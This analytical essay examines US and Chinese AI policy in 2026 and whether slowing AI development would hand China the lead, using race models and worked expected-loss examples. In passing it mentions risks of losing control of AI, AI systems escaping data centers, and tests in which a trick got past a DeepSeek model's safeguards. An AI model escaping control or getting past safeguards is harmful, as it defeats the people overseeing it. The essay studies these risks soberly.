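The administration restricted AI companies several times in 2026 while its officials said nothing must slow them down. Even in May, when Trump shelved the order, the White House was reportedly preventing Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

In June Trump issued an order after all, setting up a voluntary framework for government access to top models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the May draft. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare,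 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Sacks had feared something much like this, but under a later president.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

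Officials were willing to accept some restrictions despite competition with China. Taking an American company's best models off the market for more than two weeks is a real setback in a close race, and officials would have had trouble justifying these steps if they had cared only about staying ahead.

But these measures dealt with who could use a model, when a company could release it and how it checked its own work. They did not limit how fast companies could train new models. Some of them may have seemed useful for competing with China. Export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, so officials could have seen the June withdrawal as protecting the American lead, which makes it weaker evidence that they were willing to fall behind.

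Officials also seem to have acted on the warnings they believed. Mythos could find flaws in the software that banks and hospitals use, and Bessent treated that danger as urgent. A loss of control over AI is harder to demonstrate in advance, and Trump dismissed the most extreme version of it. His administration might therefore have refused a pause even if China had no advanced AI.

A good test would be a case where officials fully accepted a warning about loss of control, could reduce the danger only by slowing development, and refused because of China. Bessent's 8 September statement comes closest, but he did not say how much of that week's warnings he believed. In October he criticized "alarmism" about AI but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

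### Why Beijing saw containment

The Chinese government's first response to talk of a slowdown was hostile. Amodei's September essay called for slower AI development and asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

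The essay was very weak evidence about American policy, because Amodei runs a private company and Bessent had rejected a pause four days before Amodei published it. But the ministry had more reason to be suspicious of the proposal itself. Amodei wanted China to cooperate in pacing AI while the democracies kept their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was asking for China's help while trying to hold China back.

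China could agree to slow AI down and still fall further behind. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and both countries agree to develop AI at half their normal speed for two years. Each would make a year's worth of normal progress, so the American lead would stay at six months' worth. But if tighter chip controls cut China's speed in half again, China would make only six months' worth of progress, and the American lead would double.

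Amodei's two requests fit together from an American point of view, because a country with a larger lead can slow down for longer before its rival catches up. But much as in the security dilemma, a measure that makes it safer for the United States to slow down makes slowing down look more dangerous to China.

Other Chinese commentators doubted that the Americans meant it. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Ma thought American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving fast. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times chose these experts and presented them as agreeing, so their comments reflect the official line better than the range of Chinese opinion. American critics also accuse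 Anthropic of the same motive.

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said more generally that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hinder the global governance of AI.

### Beijing's own rules

The Chinese government rejected Amodei's plan but shares some of his concerns. The same week, it published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. The new edition covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models, and AI that improves itself, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, who researches Chinese AI policy, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between the government and Amodei.

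A government can list a risk in a framework without committing to slow down for it. China's latest five-year plan makes spreading AI through the economy a main strategy, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it regards AI as central to its sovereignty. This doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a proposal it had helped write.

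China has also been building its own forum for such proposals. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding document, but no major Western democracy joined. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training programs for people from developing countries and called open-source AI a "historic opportunity".

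The organization gives China more influence over international rules, but it is a poor place to negotiate a slowdown as long as the United States does not join. The American government was competing for the same countries. In a cable dated the day before the launch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of money.

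China has worked with Western governments on AI safety before. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on the subject, in 2023.

### Talks about risks, not speed

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI before Amodei's essay. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they talked about how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Beijing was interested only because the United States was ahead. If he was right, slowing down first would weaken the American negotiating position. But his reasoning would also justify staying ahead for as long as the talks lasted, so it is hard to see when Washington would be ready to negotiate about speed.

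On 16 September, eight days after declaring that the United States could not pause, Bessent said the country was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The two sides then held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

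Xi visited Washington the following week. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the two governments agreed to a regular AI dialogue, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement in almost the same words, but wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

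Bessent described the plans in more detail in a November speech in New York. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he expected them to alert each other to serious incidents. He spoke of "keeping human judgement firmly in command of the technology" but did not commit the United States to slowing down. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, told the same audience that cooperation might not solve every problem but that none could be solved without it.

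An incident channel mainly helps prevent miscalculation. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But neither government could use the channel to find out whether the other was secretly training a more capable model, so it does little to reduce the fear that a rival will gain an advantage. Exchanging test methods could help more in the long run, because any agreement to slow down would need a shared way to measure what a model can do.

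Both governments' published descriptions of the dialogue mention risks, benefits and incidents, but not the pace of development. Bessent may well be right that China would refuse to pause. In 1950 Truman's advisers were also sure that Stalin would refuse a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, and they never worked out an offer that could have tested that belief.

### Amodei's condition

In a post on X on 6 December, Amodei opposed a pause by Anthropic alone or by the American industry alone. He said he would support a global pause that included China and that other countries could verify. He wrote that the chances of China joining were "very low", "but we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

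Amodei and Bessent both rule out an American pause without China. Bessent presented China's refusal as settling the question, while Amodei thinks China would probably refuse but still wants governments to ask. If the danger is as great as Amodei believes, even a small chance of agreement would be worth a serious diplomatic effort.

Amodei considered a global slowdown more realistic than a full pause. Democracies would adopt their own controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, and China would limit its development because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. This would require less trust than a treaty, since each side would be acting in its own interest. But it relies on the export controls that Chinese officials had condemned in September, and China could respond by putting more money into domestic chips and models instead of slowing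 down.

Amodei also backed an effort by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to create a global system for regulating AI safety. Burnham hoped to reach an agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

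## Does the argument that slowing down hands the lead to China hold up?

The argument is strongest against a long American pause that China does not join. It is much weaker against short delays, safety rules, or a slowdown that both countries can check. Anyone who wants to rule out all of these needs five premises:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. The American lead is small enough for a pause to lose it.
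3. A Chinese lead would be decisive, or at least very harmful.
4. That harm outweighs the harm that the warnings describe.
5. The only choices are full speed and a unilateral pause.

The argument also assumes, usually without stating it, that American racing does not make China race harder.

### Would China keep going?

Chinese advisers say slowing down would hand China the lead. Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

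Chinese companies are also spending heavily. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), with more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's plan to argue against a moratorium, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

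A country can develop AI quickly without racing to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find no clear public sign that China is trying to get there first, and less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organizations connected with the United States. This evidence is limited, because a government racing in secret would also give few public signs.

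*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as "fast follow". In this account, China accepts models one or two years behind the best American ones while it spends about a decade catching up in chip production. It also tries to deploy AI in factories, drones and weapons faster than the United States does. Alexander drew mostly on personal conversations, so his account is an informed impression of Chinese policy.

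The Chinese government worries about AI but does not want to slow its development. In September, its minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

China's speed also depends partly on America's. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining how it worked. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the release alone showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. The American Bravo test helped Soviet bomb designers in much the same way in 1954.

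If American companies paused, Chinese companies would probably keep going. They could catch up by copying American work, but to get ahead they would have to make new advances themselves.

### How large is the American lead?

One widely quoted figure suggests that almost any pause would end the American lead. Hajdari, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that in March 2026 the best American model was only 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese one. Two months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the American lead at several months or more, and argued that tighter chip controls and similar measures could extend it to between one and two years.

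These estimates measure different things. The 39-point gap appears to come from a chess-style rating based on people's choices between two models' answers. On such a scale, the higher-rated model would win about 56 percent of comparisons, but that is weak evidence of which one can do harder work.

Chinese companies also train models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges made for this purpose through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A model trained this way may do well on familiar questions even if its developer could not have built it alone. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

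A lead measured in months is also hard to interpret, because six months is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. Both estimates date from the spring, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September.

The American advantage in computing power is larger. The first four figures below come from Astral Codex Ten, which takes its 2026 figures from projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The last figure comes from Anthropic.

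| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Total computing power in 2025 | About 10 times |
| Computing power added in 2026, without smuggling to China | 31 times |
| Computing power added in 2026, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times |
| Computing power added in 2026, if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 times |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 compared with that of Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker | About 25 times |

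Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. AI laws like California's and New York's require companies to publish safety policies, test their models for catastrophic abilities and report dangers. Alexander estimates that complying adds about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and guesses that later rules might add another 1 percent. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage only to about 9.8, while selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about two.

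Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from limits on their access to chips. Even so, anyone whose main concern is the American lead has much more reason to worry about chip sales to China than about safety tests.

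A pause would use up more of the American lead over China than a safety test would. If every American company paused for six months, the United States could lose a lead of several months, though it would still have the computing power to win it back. If only one company paused, the country would lose very little, because other American companies are rarely more than a few months behind. A company that cites China as a reason not to pause on its own therefore has to explain why its American rivals could not keep the lead without it.

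### How much harm would a Chinese lead do?

Anthropic makes a serious case that a Chinese lead in AI would matter a great deal. If a Chinese company had built something like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it and could have broken into American infrastructure. The government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and more powerful systems could replace many of the people it needs to enforce its rule. A lead in AI could also speed up research on chips and weapons, which would make the lead harder to reverse.

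Even a short lead might be dangerous. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch compare the AI contest to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which had no finish line and made each side fear falling behind at any moment. If President Xi Jinping thought China had caught up only briefly, he might attack Taiwan before the chance disappeared.

But one of their examples also counts against racing. Japanese leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they expected their dependence on it to grow. A China that saw the United States pulling steadily ahead would be in a similar position, and might also decide to act before it lost the chance.

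Arbel and Tokson doubt that either country can win a lasting advantage. Knowledge about AI spreads through published research, copied models, spies and employees who change jobs. They think the leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering, disabling or threatening to destroy its rival. But many nuclear weapons are not connected to networks that an AI system could attack, so the rival could still retaliate.

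Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the leaders have kept their advantage for decades because it depends on factories and skills that are hard to copy. AI similarly depends on chips, but the United States and its allies are ahead in those. A Chinese lead would rest mainly on better methods, which spread more easily.

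A pause of a few months probably wouldn't give China a lasting lead over the United States. If the lead can change hands in a few months, the United States could regain it, especially with ten times the computing power. China's lead could last if AI began improving itself so quickly during the pause that whoever was ahead stayed ahead. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, though METR's finding that AI was already nearly doubling the pace of improvement at Anthropic makes that less certain. But if AI did start improving itself that quickly, the danger of losing control of it would also be greatest.

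### Would it be worse than losing control?

An AI system that nobody could control would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country built it, so building it first is no protection. Anyone who defends racing despite this risk has to argue either that Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to lose control or that a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as a loss of control.

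Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by an American government center, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These tests mostly concern misuse by people, so they are only indirect evidence about loss of control.

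The other defense is that a Chinese lead could produce a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised this fear in 2024 when he urged the United States to race. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator at home.

Many specialists take loss of control seriously. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10 percent or more. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang warn that officials might knowingly accept a risk this high. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead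 than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than nuclear war.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how these judgments combine. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10 percent if the United States continues and keeps its lead, 5 percent if it pauses and keeps its lead, and 15 percent if China takes the lead. Suppose also that a disaster counts as a loss of 1, and a Chinese lead without disaster as a loss of 0.2.

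Continuing has an expected loss of 0.10. Pausing has an expected loss of 0.05 if the United States stays ahead. If China takes the lead, the expected loss is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32. If a pause loses the lead with probability q, its expected loss is therefore

0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.32 × q = 0.05 + 0.27q

Pausing is better when this is less than 0.10, or when q is below about 0.19. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

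| Assumption | Pausing is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 0.19 |
| A Chinese lead does no harm unless it ends in disaster | 0.50 |
| A Chinese lead is as bad as disaster | 0.05 |
| All three disaster risks are twice as high (20, 10 and 30 percent) | 0.29 |
| All three disaster risks are a fifth as high (2, 1 and 3 percent) | 0.05 |
| A pause lowers the disaster risk only from 10 to 9 percent | 0.04 |
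| The United States has a 10 percent chance of losing the lead even if it continues | 0.27 |

Believing the warnings makes pausing more attractive even though, in this example, it would be more dangerous for China to lead. People who agree about China may therefore disagree about pausing because they differ on how likely disaster is.

Even a short delay can be a mistake. Six weeks might lower the risk only from 10 to 9.5 percent, and the delay would then be worthwhile only if its chance of losing the lead were below about 2 percent. With a lead of several months, the chance could well be that small. A two-year unilateral pause might reduce the risk much more, but it would very probably lose the lead, and with these figures it would be worse than continuing.

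### Are there only two choices?

A defender of racing can argue that the alternatives to a unilateral pause are either too small to matter or unachievable. A worldwide slowdown is difficult. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

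Monitoring large stocks of chips could help for a while, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centers would then miss some projects. Still, a slowdown of a few years would give safety researchers more time.

The United States could also use part of its lead to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the country to race, thought a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage for this purpose. If American companies had the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, they could delay for six months and still be six to 18 months ahead. If they led by only several months, the same delay might use up the whole lead.

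This plan works only if the leader actually pauses and uses the time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. A law that set the length of the delay in advance would be more reliable than a promise to slow down later, when a rival might be closer.

Some safety measures would help the United States compete. Better security at data centers makes it harder for AI systems to escape and for Chinese spies to steal them. Chips that report their location would help inspectors verify a slowdown and, in the meantime, help officials catch smugglers.

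### Why rivals cut corners

Whether rivals could keep to a slowdown depends on what each gains by breaking it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

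A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose first that none of the n teams knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also becomes more likely to ruin a victory it would have had anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

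s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike one another more. They take more when ability matters more than cutting corners (a high μ).

If every team knows every other team's ability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best two. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e, or choose complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. If it were more cautious, the second team would be tempted to take the risk and overtake it. When the two are nearly equal in ability, the leader takes almost no precautions.

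The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position chooses a level of safety that suits the average case. A leader that learns a rival is just behind has a reason to cut its precautions. When each team knows only its own ability, the weaker teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When enmity is high, this makes disaster less likely than it is with full information, but the order is reversed in the second row.

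### When rivals would slow down

Roussel and colleagues adapted this model to two countries deciding whether to race or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but the winner then has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1, and loss of control harms both countries by an amount C. W, which is at most 1, is how much better a safe victory is than losing to a rival that keeps control.

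If the countries are level, W is 1, and both know fairly well what it would take to build superintelligence (an uncertainty setting of 0.1 in the model), the formulas imply that both race when C is below about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. In between, each does better to match the other's choice. The worked example falls in this middle range, because a safe Chinese victory that is a fifth as bad as disaster corresponds to C = 4.

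In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and think it describes the contest over superintelligence. A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma. But Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which a leading country pauses and the one behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. American opponents of a pause fear something close to this.

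The model assumes that a country that pauses and still wins runs no risk, which favors pausing. Two of its developers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and AI development at a speed of at most 1. Once the leading model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any moment. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

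In the simplest version, the disaster rate λ is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Companies that are level with each other and with safety research can then keep to its pace if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth both companies would get if both raced. But racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the growth one company gives up by slowing while the other races. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When λ is between them, the companies may race even though both would prefer a joint slowdown, because neither can bring it about alone.

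Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to maintain. If rivals can see a model only when its developer releases it, a year after building it, a company that secretly returned to full speed while its rival stayed at half speed (g = 0.5) would be six months' progress ahead before the rival noticed. When the danger is in the middle range, a long enough delay before release makes cheating worthwhile, and the slowdown collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators like METR could prevent this by revealing progress earlier.

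Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals can raise the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps. The results differ mainly because of timing. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, so a leader that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, the companies keep watching each other, and each knows that the other will speed up if it detects cheating. Openness is therefore safest when it comes with an agreement to slow down. Without one, each side may mainly use the information to judge how hard it has to race.

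### Does racing provoke China?

Defenders of racing can reply that China was going to compete anyway, as its 2017 plan suggests. Qi quotes Chinese experts who see both American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as ways of containing China. If Beijing interprets every American policy as hostile, the speed of American companies may not change its plans much.

But racing could affect how fast and how carefully China develops AI. Arbel and Tokson expect a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's investment as proof that the race is real. Rendall and colleagues think China may not be racing yet but could feel compelled to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Both also worked on the paper with Rendall, and Dung worked on the one with Roussel, so the judgments in these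 three papers are not independent.

Direct evidence is scarce, though the Soviet leadership did expand its hydrogen bomb program within weeks of Truman's announcement in 1950. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. These players are a poor stand-in for the Chinese government, but if Chinese developers reacted the same way, an American attempt to pull further ahead could make them less careful.

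In the worked example, suppose that racing makes China take more risks, which raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 13 percent if the United States continues. Pausing would then be better whenever the chance that it would lose the United States the lead was below about 30 percent, instead of 19 percent.

Racing might also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that cares about survival has a strong reason to stop the leader by force before it builds one.

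Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over data centers that look harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

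In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any country that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by striking its data centers. They hope this threat will keep the peace. If the threat is credible, it gives each country a reason not to race for sole control.

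Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think mutual sabotage probably won't work. Hacking might not stop a large project for long, and bombing data centers could start a nuclear war. Each country would also have to recognize when the other had gone too far, and AI progress is much harder to observe than missiles. A government that expected sabotage might spread out and hide its data centers, which would make a slowdown harder to verify.
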